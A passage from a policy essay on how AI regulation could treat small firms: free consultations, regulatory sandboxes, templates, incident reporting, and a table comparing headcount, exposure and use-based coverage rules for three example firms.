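When a small firm's product is risky and the firm can't afford to make it safe, the government can help. OSHA funds a free consultation programme for employers, mainly those with up to 250 workers at a site and 500 in total. State agencies and universities send advisers to look for hazards and suggest remedies. The advisers don't issue fines, but employers must agree to correct any serious hazards they find, and those that refuse may face an inspection.

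It is hard to tell how many injuries the programme prevents. Employers volunteer for it, so they are probably more careful than average and might have had fewer accidents anyway. RAND found that inspections without penalties achieved little on average, which suggests that advice without fines may not achieve much either. But an employer that asked for a visit and promised to fix any problems found is more likely to act than one that never wanted an inspector.

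A similar service for AI could give the companion firm access to the suicide-risk specialist it lacks. Free advice would work better if firms also had a duty to test, because that duty would give them a reason to ask for advice.

AI sandboxes, in which firms develop a product under a regulator's supervision, offer more intensive help. Under the EU AI Act, they are generally free for SMEs. A firm that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The best evidence comes from British finance, where Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020) that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. The extra capital helps small firms, but it doesn't show that their customers were any safer. Sandboxes also take up a lot of officials' time, so they can help only a small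 share of the firms that adapt AI models.

Standard templates can reach every firm at almost no cost, and they are most useful for routine information. There is little evidence that they make products safer, and a firm can fill one in by copying another firm's answers. A template for triage tools could make copying harder by requiring the number of missed emergencies instead of a description of the testing process.

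Incident reporting needs less adjustment for size than most duties. Bommasani and colleagues note that a firm bears the cost only when something goes wrong, and that regulators can ask for more documentation after a serious incident than after a minor one. A florist whose chatbot never hurts anyone would have almost nothing to do. The main weakness is under-reporting, which they acknowledge has been a problem even where reporting is compulsory, as with vaccine reactions. They propose combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. For the companion firm, reports from users or their families might be the only way to learn about a dangerous conversation the firm missed.

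Suppliers can also share their test results. Bommasani and colleagues suggest excusing developers from some compulsory reporting if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. That would give suppliers a reason to produce the results, though firms that fine-tune models would still need their own tests. If suppliers also disclosed which firms use their models, as Raman and colleagues want, a regulator that found a fault in a model could warn all those firms at once, including small ones unaware of the regulator.

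### Three firms under four rules

The table applies four rules to the example firms. The headcount rule exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff. The exposure rule covers systems that reach at least 100,000 people a year. The use-based rule covers health, credit and hiring, a short version of the AI Act's list. Based on the invented figures given earlier, a firm counts as over-regulated if the duty would cost more than the harm it prevents, and as missed if it escapes a duty that would be worth its cost.

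| Rule | Companion firm (6 staff, 2 million people) | Clinic group (40 staff, 20,000 people) | Retailer (5,000 staff, 250,000 people) | Over-regulated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount exemption | exempt | exempt | covered | retailer | companion firm and clinic group |
| Equal duties | covered | covered | covered | retailer | nobody |
| Exposure tiers | covered | exempt | covered | retailer | clinic group |
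| Use-based tiers | exempt | covered | exempt | nobody | companion firm |

The headcount exemption produces the wrong result for all three firms. Of the three, equal duties are wrong only for the retailer, and that error is cheap, since the retailer would spend about €83,000 a year to prevent €40,000 of harm. But equal duties would also cover the florist and thousands of businesses like it, which could least afford the waste.

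Moving the exposure threshold doesn't help much. A threshold of 10,000 people would include the clinic group but still cover the retailer, and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million would exempt all three firms.

The use-based rule misses the companion firm only because companionship isn't on its list. Legislators can add companionship, as Colorado has in effect done with its separate chatbot law, but they have to notice a new kind of product before they can list it. Until they do, a user threshold could cover unlisted uses. A threshold of a million people would cover the companion firm but not the retailer.
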